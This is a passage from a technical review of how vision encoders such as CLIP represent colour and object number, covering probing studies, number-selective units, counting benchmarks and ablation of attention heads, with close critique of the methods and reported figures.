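| 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

Equalising brightness lowered the probes' accuracy by 4 to 5 points at every model size, so differences in brightness had helped them a little. On equalised images, the largest model scored only 6.2 points higher than the smallest, despite having about 50 times as many parameters.

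Converting an image to grayscale might still leave some trace of its original colour. To check, Chen and colleagues took pairs of images showing the same object in its usual colour and in a false one, such as a blue strawberry, and converted them all to grayscale. A probe for the false colour scored close to its baseline. Probes for the usual colour scored well above theirs, and about equally well on both versions. If these probes had relied on traces of the surface colour, they should have done worse on the falsely coloured versions.

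This does not mean the encoder has stored the fact that strawberries are red. Grayscale images keep texture, material and the pattern of light and dark, which can be enough to place an object in a broad group. A probe could learn that leafy things tend to be green and furry things brown, and so give the right colour for a plant or animal that the encoder cannot identify. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a flaw, since they set out to study colour as it follows from the object. But it makes the accuracies an uncertain measure of how much the encoder has learned about any particular kind of object.

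They tested the link between colour and object identity more directly by training a second probe to name the object. Both probes generally improved from the early to the middle layers, and their accuracies rose and fell together most closely in CLIP and DINOv2. In some models, however, the colour probe got worse in the last layers while the object probe kept improving.

The researchers then compared the two probes' predictions on each class. If the object probe classified a grey lemon as a lime and the colour probe predicted green, they counted this as agreement, because green is the canonical colour of limes. In the later layers of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Swin-V2, the probes agreed about 55–65% of the time, while the colour probe predicted the true object's canonical colour only 40–44% of the time. Mistakes about colour thus often went with mistakes about the object. Some of this is expected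 from the design, because the colour probe had not been trained on lemons but had probably been trained on limes, so a vector that resembled those of limes would push both probes towards the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures show what a linear probe can extract from the vectors, but don't show what a classifier uses to identify an object.

A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information is gone. The same study examined vision-language models, in which a language model takes the encoder's vectors as input. In two of them, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, further training made canonical colour and especially object class harder for a linear probe to read from the encoder. Both became readable again in the vectors inside the language model, so the encoder must still have contained the information in a form that the probes could not use. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the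 recovery for object class happened in the component that connects the encoder to the language model.

### Two forms of colour to remove

An encoder holds colour in at least two forms: the visible colour of a surface in the image, and the canonical colour associated with the kind of object shown. Removing visible colour may leave canonical colour in place. If an edit deletes "yellow surface" from an early layer, later layers can still recognise a banana by its outline, and a probe may then detect yellow again. A researcher could mistake this for a failed removal, or conclude that colour is unimportant when the network still has a colour cue.

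Removing canonical colour is riskier, because in Chen and colleagues' dataset an object's class determines its canonical colour, so a classifier that names the object correctly also identifies the colour. If an edit removed every trace of canonical colour from the vectors, no classifier could identify the colour more often than the baseline of 13.98%. No classifier could therefore name more than 13.98% of the objects correctly, however well the encoder had represented their shapes and even if the classifier made no use of colour. Linear erasure is less drastic, since it blocks only linear classifiers, but it can damage information about the object's identity in the same way.

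Visible colour has no built-in tie to an object's identity. If the images showed every class equally often in every colour, an edit could in principle remove visible colour without affecting the class. But most bananas in ordinary photographs are yellow, so a probe trained to find "yellow" will pick up both the surface's colour and the object, and an edit based on that probe will remove some of both.

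Recoloured images can separate the colour actually present from the object's canonical colour, as can photographs of oddly coloured things like the yellow aubergine in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*. A researcher could train a probe on such images to predict the colour present, then remove the information the probe uses from the encoder's representation. Applying object and canonical-colour probes to grey images before and after the edit would show whether it had also removed part of the object's identity.

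## Does a vision encoder hold the number of objects?

Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported similar units in a network that had learned only to name objects, which suggested that object recognition produces a sense of number as a by-product. Other researchers soon disputed this. More recent studies have examined CLIP, which often matches pictures to captions that give the wrong number of objects, and vision-language models, which people can ask how many objects an image shows.

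### Number-selective units

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes and then criticises the 2019 experiment by Nasr and colleagues, who trained a CNN with eight convolutional layers on ImageNet. They then showed it images containing 1 dot or an even number of dots from 2 to 30, and recorded the responses of all 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer. A unit is one filter at one position in the image, so each filter accounts for many units.

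Because total area and density tend to change with number, the researchers used three sets of images:

- The standard set had round dots of random size and spacing.
- The first control set kept the total area and the density of the dots the same for every number.
- The second control set had items of different shapes and kept the area of their convex hull the same. The convex hull is the outline that a rubber band stretched around all the items would make.

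The researchers used seven images for each combination of the three sets and 16 numbers, 336 in total. They then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each unit to test whether its average response differed between numbers, whether it differed between sets, and whether the effect of number depended on the set (an interaction). They called a unit number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the set nor the interaction did. For example, a unit that responded to total area would respond more to 20 dots than to 2 in the standard set but not in the first control set, so it should show an interaction and be excluded.

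By this test, 3,601 units, or 9.6%, were number-selective. Each had a preferred number of dots, and its response weakened gradually as the number shown got further from the preferred one. More units preferred small numbers than large ones. The average tuning curves of units with the same preferred number closely resembled those of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex.

A unit whose responses were pure noise would pass all three conditions with a probability of about 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098, so about 370 units would pass by chance. The reported figure is ten times higher, so some property of the dot images must have affected these units, though it is less clear that this property was number.

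### What more images revealed

Zhang and Wu argued that 336 images were too few to test 37,632 units. They repeated the analysis with 5 to 100 images for each combination of number and set. They also tested an untrained network with random weights and a network of the same design that they had trained to count dots.

| Network | Images per combination | Number-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet (2019 result) | 7 | 9.6% |
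| Trained on ImageNet | 20 | about 2% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 80 | 0% |
| Random weights | 7 | 12.8% |
| Trained to count dots | 100 | about 60% |

Zhang and Wu's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the object-recognition network has no number sense. A unit counts as selective only if the image set has no significant effect on its response. A test with few images can easily miss a real effect, while a test with more images detects smaller differences between the sets, so more units fail. If the units had been responding at random, about 1% would have passed however many images the researchers used. The fall to zero therefore suggests that the dots' appearance affects almost every unit, but many of these units may also respond to the number of dots.

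Edge length is one property that could explain this pattern. Suppose n round dots of equal size cover a total area A. Each has a radius of √(A/πn), so the total length of their outlines is

P = 2√(πAn).

In the standard set, where dot size does not depend on number, four times as many dots have about four times the total edge length. In the control set, where total area is constant, they still have twice the edge length. A unit that responded to edges would therefore respond more to larger numbers in both sets, but at different rates. That difference might not show up in a small sample but would in a large one. Neither paper's results show that edges are the cause, but a unit like this could pass the original test without registering number.

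Units can meet the strict test when the task requires it, as they did in the network trained to count. But that network's accuracy depended on how the dots looked. It gave the right number for 95.6% of new images that resembled its training images, but for only 64.2% when dot sizes varied 50% more. It stayed accurate for 1, 2 and 4 dots and got worse for larger numbers.

### Number in networks that have learned nothing

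The random network had more number-selective units than the trained one, which more directly challenges the idea that object recognition produces them. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also found such units after randomly rearranging the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Rearranging keeps the values that training produced and changes only their order. Zhang and Wu drew new random values, so their result cannot come from what training left behind.

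The two groups draw opposite conclusions from similar observations. Zhang and Wu take number units in an untrained network as proof that the test is faulty, while Jang and colleagues think such units may explain why newborn animals can already estimate number. On either view, learning to recognise objects doesn't create the units.

A later review, *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that research on both trained and untrained networks explained number-selective units as weighted sums of units whose activity increases or decreases with number. Suppose one unit responds to 1, 4, 10 and 30 dots with 0, 6, 9 and 10, and another responds with 10, 9, 6 and 0. A unit that adds them will respond with 10, 15, 15 and 10, so it will appear to prefer a middling number, although one of its inputs increases with the number of dots and the other decreases. A random network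 probably contains many such inputs, since adding dots changes the amount of light, dark and edge in the image.

Training may still matter for photographs, where a network has to separate objects from a background before it can register how many there are. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one and concluded that exposure to pictures produces a representation of number in real scenes. The paper calls this representation, which is spread over many units, a "group coding", and suggests that it may come from learning to separate objects from their background. If so, learning to recognise objects could produce some information about number as a side effect.

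Tasks that do depend on number can produce a much clearer representation. In *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2021), a network saw a scene before and after an action and had to tell whether an object had been added, one had been removed, or all of them had been shaken into new positions. Registering whether the number went up or down helps to tell adding from removing. The training scenes never contained more than three objects, but the network's internal vectors for scenes with up to 30 lay along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. In one version the objects varied in size and contrast, so overall brightness was a poor guide to their number.

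Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, studied a network trained to recognise objects and found units that responded most to images with no items. Removing these units specifically impaired judgements of zero. This is evidence that the units mattered for judging number, but it doesn't show whether the network needs them for recognising objects, such as telling a banana from a lemon.

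### CLIP and captions that contain a number

CLIP learned from captions, some of which mention how many objects a picture shows. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) tested whether it had learned to count. They built CountBench, a set of 540 images from the web, each with two to ten objects of one kind. For each image, they wrote nine versions of its caption, one for each number from two to ten, and checked which version CLIP placed closest to the image. A standard CLIP model chose the right number for 31.67% of the images, compared with 11% for guessing. A larger version did reasonably well on two, three and four objects but failed on higher numbers.

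Paiss and colleagues suggest several reasons why CLIP counts poorly. Captions rarely give exact numbers above about five, because people write "a group of" or "many" instead of counting. When they searched a public collection of 400 million images for captions whose number matched the objects in the picture, Paiss and colleagues found over 158,000 for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". Numbers in captions also often refer to something else, such as an age, an address or a phone model. During training, CLIP can also usually match an image to its caption from the nouns alone.

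They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on captions with verified counts. For each one, they made a false caption by changing only the number, so that "three running horses" might become "four running horses". If i is the image's vector, t the vector of the true caption and t′ that of the false one, the extra training loss for that image is

−log[ exp(i·t) / (exp(i·t) + exp(i·t′)) ].

The loss falls as the image's vector becomes more similar to the true caption than to the false one. The captions share the same nouns and differ in a single word, so matching the image to the nouns alone doesn't lower the loss. The researchers combined this loss with CLIP's ordinary one to preserve what the model had already learned. They also fine-tuned a copy on ordinary captions only, to separate the effect of the counting data from that of further training.

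| Model | Right number on CountBench | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.67% | 62.93% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 32.94% | 64.97% |
| Fine-tuned to count as well | 75.93% | 64.06% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled, but the model became no better at naming objects. Its ImageNet accuracy was 0.9 points lower than that of the copy fine-tuned on ordinary captions. The two models differed by less than two points on ten of the eleven image collections tested, and on the eleventh, a set of satellite images, the model trained to count scored four points lower. Being able to tell five objects from six evidently does little to help a model name them. However, this comparison does not rule out that the original model uses a rougher sense of number, such as the difference between one sled dog and a team.

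CLIP's poor score on CountBench may be due to its text encoder rather than its image encoder. If the text encoder gave "three dogs" and "six dogs" almost the same vector, CLIP would fail the test however well the image encoder represented number. Paiss and colleagues cite earlier evidence that CLIP attends mainly to nouns and often ignores numbers. They also trained an image generator on text vectors from their fine-tuned model. It drew the requested number of objects 40.35% of the time, compared with 24.12% for a generator that used the original CLIP, so at least part of the improvement from fine-tuning seems to be in the text encoder.

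### Counting in recent models

Models that combine an encoder with a language model now count small sets fairly well but still fail on larger ones. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) asked sixteen such models to count identical cubes or spheres in short synthetic videos. The number of objects ranged from 5 to 50, with equally many videos for each number tested. The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, gave the exact number in 27.6% of the videos, and GPT-5.4 did so in 25.7%. Twenty people who viewed the same frames as the models averaged 90.8% on a subset of the videos.

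GPT-5.4 was right 95% of the time with five objects but only 7% with twenty. Gemini-3.1-pro was right 93% of the time with five. Many errors were small, however. GPT-5.4 came within 10% of the true number in 70.5% of all the videos.

Some correct answers were probably coincidences, since a model that favours certain numbers can appear to count well when the true number is one of them. A smaller model, LLaVA-Video-7B, answered "20" 716 times in 2,600 videos and never answered "40". It scored 95% on videos with 20 objects and 0% on videos with 40.

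Chapus and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the vision encoders, which they say represent number poorly because their training captions contain little information about it. Other studies from 2026 place the main failure in the language model.

### Readable counts behind wrong answers

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a very small model, with a two-layer vision encoder and a two-layer language model, to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards and ignore the white ones. The training pictures contained at most 49 black stones, although the language model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text. The model counted up to 49 stones without error, but its accuracy fell to zero at 50 and above.

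The researchers then trained a probe f to decide from the encoder's vector for a single patch whether that patch contained a black stone. Adding up its answers over all 361 patches gave what they call the hidden number:

N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁).

This sum matched the true number for up to 120 stones, so the encoder had kept the stones distinguishable even when the model's answer was wrong. Pang and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained model, using boards with up to 20 stones. The probe's sum was off by less than 0.1 on average, while the model's answers began to deviate from the true number above about four stones.

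But the encoder did not do the adding in this test. Each stone was the size of one patch, so the probe only had to distinguish a black stone from a white one or an empty point, which it might have done from the raw pixels. The result shows that the encoder retains information about the stones, but it doesn't show that any of its vectors holds the total.

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes to predict the total itself. They showed four vision-language models, two from InternVL2 and two from Qwen3-VL, photographs from CountBench and synthetic images of one to nine coloured shapes. Most types of probe recovered the number accurately from the language model's vectors, and almost perfectly for Qwen3-VL-8B. Separate probes could often predict whether the model would answer incorrectly.

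El-Shangiti and colleagues also probed the vision encoders. The best probes reached their highest accuracy within the first five to ten layers. Probes did better on the average of all patch vectors than on the last patch vector. They think this is because the information is spread over the whole image.

Averaging can also create a readable count. Suppose that each object covers m of the L patches and adds the same vector u to each of them. For n objects, the average of the patch vectors then contains

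(n · m / L) · u,

which grows in proportion to n even if no patch vector carries any information about the total. The synthetic shapes all had the same size, so the total coloured area also grew with their number, and a probe could have used that instead. El-Shangiti and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the probes that predict errors from the encoder's vectors. These probes may simply detect crowded images, on which the models make more mistakes.

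### Changing the count inside the model

Pang and colleagues tested whether their small model used the vectors the probe had identified. They chose images with at most 49 black stones, where the model always answered correctly, and masked the encoder outputs for one to five randomly chosen stones so that the language model could not attend to them. If the model counted from these vectors, its answer should fall by exactly the number of stones masked.

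This happened in almost every case for one to four stones, and about three quarters of the time for five (the paper gives 77.2% in one place and 73.25% in another). The researchers suspect that masking so many vectors disturbs how the language model distributes its attention. They did not repeat the experiment on Qwen3-VL-32B, so the causal result applies only to the small model.

The experiment also suggests that the encoder in that model passed on information about the individual stones and the language model added them up. Patches exchange information in a vision transformer, so the encoder could in principle have stored the total of 12 in many of its vectors. If the language model had been using such a total, masking three stones should often have left the answer at 12, but the answer fell to 9.

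El-Shangiti and colleagues intervened on the count more directly, but only in InternVL2-1B and only in its language model. Their probe had learned a direction w_c for each number c. When the model answered ŷ and the true number was y, they computed

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

and added a multiple of d to the vector at the last position of the question, just before the model answers. This pushes the vector away from the number the model gave and towards the correct one. On images of shapes in different colours, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46%. On two of the other three sets of images, it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random directions of the same length brought no such improvement and reduced accuracy as the push became stronger. Too strong a push along the probe's direction also did harm.

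The probe's direction can therefore influence the answer, but the researchers had to know the correct number to choose it, so the method does not by itself give a way to correct the model on a new image. The direction might also control only the number the model outputs, and not how it represents the objects. Pushing towards a wrong number would be a useful comparison. If the model then gave that number whatever the image showed, the direction would probably be tied to the answer rather than to the objects. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points comes from a different method, in which a probe flags likely errors and the researchers ask the model again.

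### Objects, number and names

Masking the vectors of three stones hides the stones from the language model, including their colour and position. Masking three strawberries in a photograph of five would likewise leave two. A classifier would probably still answer "strawberry", since two are enough to recognise the fruit, and this would not show that it did not use the number. If researchers masked all five, the classifier would probably fail because there would be no strawberries left to recognise. Both edits change which objects are available as well as how many there are.

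To remove a count feature, researchers would leave all five strawberries in the image and delete only the information in the encoder's vectors that distinguishes five from one or forty. The edited vectors should still encode the fruit's kind, colour and position. Researchers would also need to check that they had not instead removed information about total area, edge length or crowding.

These experiments would also have to measure how the model names the object. Pang and colleagues, El-Shangiti and colleagues, and Huang and Chang all had their models report the number instead. To test whether naming depends on number, researchers could switch off the attention head in CLIP that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "Counting", or erase the direction that a count probe uses, and then check whether the model still answers "dog sled" for a picture of a full team of dogs.

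## What happens when the attention heads for colour and counting are switched off?

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled some of CLIP's attention heads "Colors" and "Counting", but they did not test how well CLIP classifies objects without them. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) later switched off colour heads in several CLIP models. In the one model for which they give figures, accuracy on a simple benchmark fell by less than half a percentage point. A limited search found no study of how well CLIP names objects with its counting heads switched off.

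### CLIP's image vector as a sum

Each layer of CLIP's image encoder adds its output to the class token's vector. A learned matrix P then maps the final vector into the space that images and texts share. Gandelsman and colleagues write the resulting vector for an image I as

M(I) = P·z⁰ + Σₗ P·aₗ + Σₗ P·mₗ,

where z⁰ is the class token's starting vector, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention step and the MLP in layer l add to it. The encoder also normalises the vector before applying P. The researchers build this scaling into P for each image and divide the constant part among the terms.

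The attention terms can be split further, because an attention step adds up the outputs of its heads, and each head adds up information from every position in the sequence. Head h in layer l contributes the following from position i:

c(i, l, h) = α(i, l, h) · P · W(l, h) · z(i, l−1).

Here z(i, l−1) is the vector at position i as it enters the layer, and W(l, h) is a learned matrix that determines which information the head passes on. The attention weight α(i, l, h) sets how much the head takes from that position, and each head's attention weights add up to 1.

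The researchers concentrated on ViT-L-14, a CLIP encoder with 24 layers of 16 heads. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives it 256 patches and a class token, so the attention part of the image vector is a sum of 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 vectors. Summing them over positions gives one vector per head. Summing them over layers and heads gives one vector per position, and these show which parts of the image contributed to a prediction.

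Most of these vectors have little effect on the final result. When the researchers replaced the contributions of all attention layers except the last four with their averages over ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy barely changed. It fell drastically when they replaced the last four as well, so they looked for interpretable heads among the 64 in those layers.

### Labelling a head with text

A head's vector lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so researchers can compare it with written descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,498 short descriptions of images, including extra ones for patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. Their algorithm, TextSpan, then selects descriptions for each head:

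1. Run the encoder on many images and record the head's vector for each one.
2. Calculate the dot product of every description's text vector with every recorded vector, and choose the description whose dot products vary most between images.
3. Subtract the part of each recorded vector that lies along the chosen description, and do the same to the remaining text vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough descriptions.

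Step 2 looks for variation because a description that fits every image equally well does not show what the head distinguishes. Step 3 prevents the algorithm from choosing several descriptions that mean the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers kept only the part of each head's vector that 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything outside the last four attention layers with averages. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This is limited evidence for the labels, because almost any 60 different descriptions would cover most of a head's possible output. The encoder's internal vectors have 1,024 numbers, divided among the 16 heads in a layer, so each head's output can vary in only about 64 independent directions. The ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than random directions for every number of descriptions tested,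 but this doesn't show that the first few descriptions capture a head's role.

### The heads labelled "Counting" and "Colors"

The table gives the first five descriptions that TextSpan chose for each head. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 23 is the last.

| "Counting" (layer 23, head 10) | "Colors" (layer 22, head 11) |
|---|---|
| Image with six subjects | A charcoal gray color |
| Image with four people | Sepia-toned photograph |
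| An image of the number 3 | Minimalist white backdrop |
| An image of the number 10 | High-contrast black and white |
| The number fifteen | Image with a red color |

Only the first two descriptions of the counting head are clearly about how many things an image shows. The other three could describe a picture of a written numeral, such as a house number. If ablating this head changed CLIP's predictions, that might be because CLIP had become worse at reading digits.

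The colour head's descriptions mostly concern grey, white, black and sepia, so the head may largely separate black-and-white or faded photographs from ordinary ones. That would help little in telling a lemon from a lime. Two other heads look more relevant to hue. The descriptions for layer 21, head 9 include blue, purple, pink and orange, and those for layer 22, head 10 include yellow, orange, green and pink. Layer 20, head 4 is a second candidate for counting, as its descriptions include a pair of subjects, a trio of friends and seven people.

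Gandelsman and colleagues checked the heads' labels by searching for similar images with one head at a time. They scored each pair of images by the dot product c(I) · c(I′) of the head's vectors for the two images, and retrieved the images with the highest scores. For one starting image, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned pictures of two objects.

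The check consists of a few example pictures, with no measured success rate. Pictures of two objects may also have similar layouts or amounts of empty background, and a head that responded to either would return the same images. A stricter test would use images in which the number of objects varies independently of their size and spacing.

### Ablating the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues did test whether ablating heads changes classification, but they used heads for location. Their test images came from Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often classifies a landbird as a waterbird when the background is water. The researchers read the TextSpan descriptions, picked out the heads that seemed to concern location, and replaced those heads' contributions to the image vector with their averages. The results for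 ViT-L-14 were:

| Bird and background | Intact model | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Accuracy rose when the background was misleading and hardly changed when it matched the bird. This is consistent with the ablation mainly removing the influence of the background. As a control, the researchers ran five trials, ablating ten random heads in each. The best trial raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.7% to 57.7%, so a large gain can occur without removing any particular concept.

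The effect was smaller in the other two encoders. In the largest, ViT-H-14, accuracy in the worst group rose from 37.2% to 43.3%, but accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. The ablation apparently also removed something that helped with those images, possibly information about the background.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the test on ViT-L-14 and got a smaller improvement in worst-group accuracy, from 44.5% to 61.8%. One possible reason is that the method depends on people judging which heads concern location, and Yeo and colleagues say the descriptions are often inconclusive. On CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with potentially misleading backgrounds, the method lowered ViT-L-14's accuracy on the difficult images from 66.1% to 62.5%. Ablating heads with the same kind of label can therefore raise accuracy on one dataset and lower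 it on another.

Yeo and colleagues also developed an automatic way to find the heads responsible for mistakes about birds. It uses only images whose background doesn't match the bird, and compares the heads' contributions on images that CLIP gets wrong and images that it gets right. Using a similar method, they found that different heads help CLIP name the background. Ablating those heads made CLIP much worse at naming the background, whereas ablating the heads behind the mistakes did less harm. The researchers concluded that the heads behind the mistakes represent the association between a background and a type of bird, rather than the background alone.

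The same may be true of colour. One head might encode that a surface is yellow, and another might encode the association between yellow and lemons. TextSpan could give both a colour label. Ablating the first might make CLIP worse at naming colours, while ablating the second might change which fruit it names.

Researchers could follow the Waterbirds example to test the colour heads. They would need pictures of produce in its usual colours and in unusual ones, such as the yellow aubergine that shifted an older CLIP model towards "lemon". If a colour head contributes to that mistake, ablating it should raise accuracy on the unusual pictures. If colour normally helps CLIP to recognise produce, ablating the head should also lower accuracy on the ordinary ones.

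### Colour heads on CIFAR-10

Madasu and colleagues ablated colour heads as part of a study of how consistent the TextSpan descriptions are. For each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models, they took five descriptions and had ChatGPT suggest a label, such as "Locations" or "Colors". Three other language models then judged whether each description fitted the label. The head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three judged to fit. One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand and mostly agreed with the language models.

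The researchers then switched off heads with a score of 5 by setting their attention weights to zero. They report results for object, location and colour heads in ViT-B-32, a small CLIP model, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. They tested two versions of this model, one trained by OpenAI and one trained on a dataset called DataComp, but don't say which one these results describe. The last two columns of the table show how many heads with each label scored 5 in each version.

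| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Fall | Heads in OpenAI version | Heads in DataComp version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | | | |
| Object | 86.02% | 1.58 points | 3 | 5 |
| Location | 87.02% | 0.58 points | 2 | 1 |
| Colour | 87.22% | 0.38 points | 1 | 3 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that object heads matter more than location or colour heads. But they ablated different numbers of heads for each concept, and dividing each fall by the number of heads changes the ranking. In the OpenAI version, object heads would still matter most, at 0.53 points per head, compared with 0.38 for colour and 0.29 for location. In the DataComp version, location heads would matter most, at 0.58 points per head, compared with 0.32 for object and 0.13 for colour.

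The baseline is also uncertain. The text gives 87.6% for the intact model, but the paper's table of full results gives 75.68% for the OpenAI version and 72.07% for the DataComp version. The figures for the larger ViT-L-14 also conflict, with 92.1% in the text and 86.94% or 88.29% in the table. The paper does not explain these differences. They are all much larger than a fall of 0.38 points, which would be 38 pictures in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000.

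Even with reliable figures, CIFAR-10 would be a poor test of reliance on colour, because its classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and colour does little to distinguish a ship from a horse. Images of food would be a better test. Ablating all eight heads with a score of 5 in the OpenAI version of ViT-B-32 lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes, but by only 4.4 points on CIFAR-10. However, only one of the eight is a colour head, so the larger fall cannot be attributed to colour.

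When the task is to identify the concept itself, ablating a few heads can lower accuracy much more than ablating the colour heads did on CIFAR-10. In another model, ViT-B-16, ablating the location heads lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09% at naming the country where a photograph was taken. Ablating heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

For ViT-L-14, Madasu and colleagues report that ablating the colour heads had a negligible effect. They tested two versions of this model, one of which appears to be the encoder that Gandelsman and colleagues studied. Four colour heads in that version scored 5, but the layer 22 head that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "Colors" is not among them. It is also missing from the lists of heads that scored 3, 1 and 0, so it must have scored 2 or 4. An ablation limited to heads that scored 5 would have left it active.

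The counting head in layer 23 is missing from the same lists. The other candidate for counting, in layer 20, scores 5 but is labelled "Subjects". The study reports no ablation of heads for number.

A small fall in accuracy could also be the net result of gains and losses that largely cancel, if an ablated colour head carried both useful colour information and something harmful. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for heads that make CLIP worse, regardless of what they represent. Their method typically suppressed 30–40% of the heads it considered, and it raised ViT-L's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 72.62% to 74.11%.

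### Removing colour words from captions

In *Head Pursuit* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues suppressed colour and quantity much more visibly, but in text written by the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-7B. For each attention head in its language model, they measured how much of the variation in the head's output they could reconstruct from the vectors of words on a chosen list, such as colours. They then reversed the sign of the output of the 16 heads that scored highest.

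When the altered model wrote captions for photographs, colour words almost disappeared. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The same procedure with a different list almost eliminated quantity words. The captions kept more than 80% of their original score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. As a control, the researchers altered random heads from the same layers, which did not remove colour and quantity words in the same way.

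Captioning is a different outcome from classification, because a caption can lose the word "pink" while the model still uses pink as evidence for what the object is. The intervention also takes place after the vision encoder has finished, so the encoder's vectors still contain the colour. Reversing a head's output is a stronger intervention than ablating it, which means setting it to zero. If a head adds a vector x, ablating it changes the sum by x, but reversing it changes the sum by 2x and may push the model away from colour words.

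The dachshund example shows that a model can name an object correctly while the heads that produce colour words are suppressed. The CIDEr score cannot show how often this happens, because it covers the whole caption. The score probably falls partly because people's captions mention colours.

Basile and colleagues also had the model classify images while they reversed selected heads. Heads chosen for recognising handwritten digits also mattered for recognising house numbers and traffic signs. All three kinds of image can contain numerals, so the model probably uses some of the same heads to read them. We learn little from this about object count, but the result makes it more plausible that the counting head in CLIP also responds to written numbers.

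### Direct and indirect effects

A head's *direct effect* on the final image vector is the vector it adds to the class token, which stays in the sum until the end. It also has an *indirect effect* when later layers use its output to calculate something else. Gandelsman and colleagues analysed only direct effects, and their ablation leaves the indirect ones in place.

The direct effect is easy to calculate. Let c be a head's vector for an image and c̄ its average over many images. If t₁ and t₂ are the text vectors of two classes, then replacing c with c̄ changes the first class's lead over the second by

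(t₁ − t₂) · (c̄ − c),

leaving out the final rescaling of the image vector. Suppose that CLIP prefers "lemon" to "lime" by 0.02 and that a colour head contributes 0.03 more to this lead than it does on average. Without that contribution the lead becomes −0.01, and the label changes to "lime".

This calculation covers nearly everything the counting head can do, because that head is in the last layer and only one MLP follows it. The calculation is less complete for the colour head, whose output also passes through the last attention layer. It misses most of what happens in early layers, including any use of colour to separate an object from its background.

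Madasu and colleagues switched heads off while the network was running by changing the heads' attention weights. Switching heads off this way also changes what later layers receive, so it can reveal indirect effects. But it carries a greater risk of spoofing, in which the replacement value itself distorts the output.

### Mixed heads and shared concepts

TextSpan's first descriptions reflect the largest variation in a head's output, but the head may also carry other information. Suppose a head's output has a variance of 9 along a direction for "red" and 1 along a direction for "many objects". TextSpan would choose "red" first, and a researcher might call the head a colour head. Ablating the head would remove both kinds of information. If CLIP then failed to recognise a team of sled dogs, the researcher might wrongly conclude that CLIP had relied on their colour.

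If an attention head does different jobs depending on the context, ablating it shows that it matters, but not which job was responsible for the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this problem for attention heads in general and cites an example of such a head in a small language model.

The label also depends on the available descriptions. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many heads had no clear role, and suggested that the list may have lacked a suitable description for some of them. A head that responded to crowding might receive a label about number if that was the closest description. Labels about number are especially doubtful because TextSpan relies on CLIP's own text vectors, which seem to represent number poorly. The vector for "Image with six subjects" may represent a group of people more than the number six.

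Several heads may also carry the same concept. At least four of the heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14 have mainly colour descriptions, so ablating one would leave colour information in the others. Researchers could ablate all of them together and compare the effect with ablating random heads. But a larger group is more likely to carry information about shape or texture, so ablating it would probably remove more of that information too.

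Gandelsman and colleagues also suggest that some heads may have a coherent role only in combination. For example, one head might distinguish single objects from pairs and another small groups from crowds, and neither would look like a counting head on its own. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which examines how CLIP reads text in images, describes the role of individual heads as still "underexplored".

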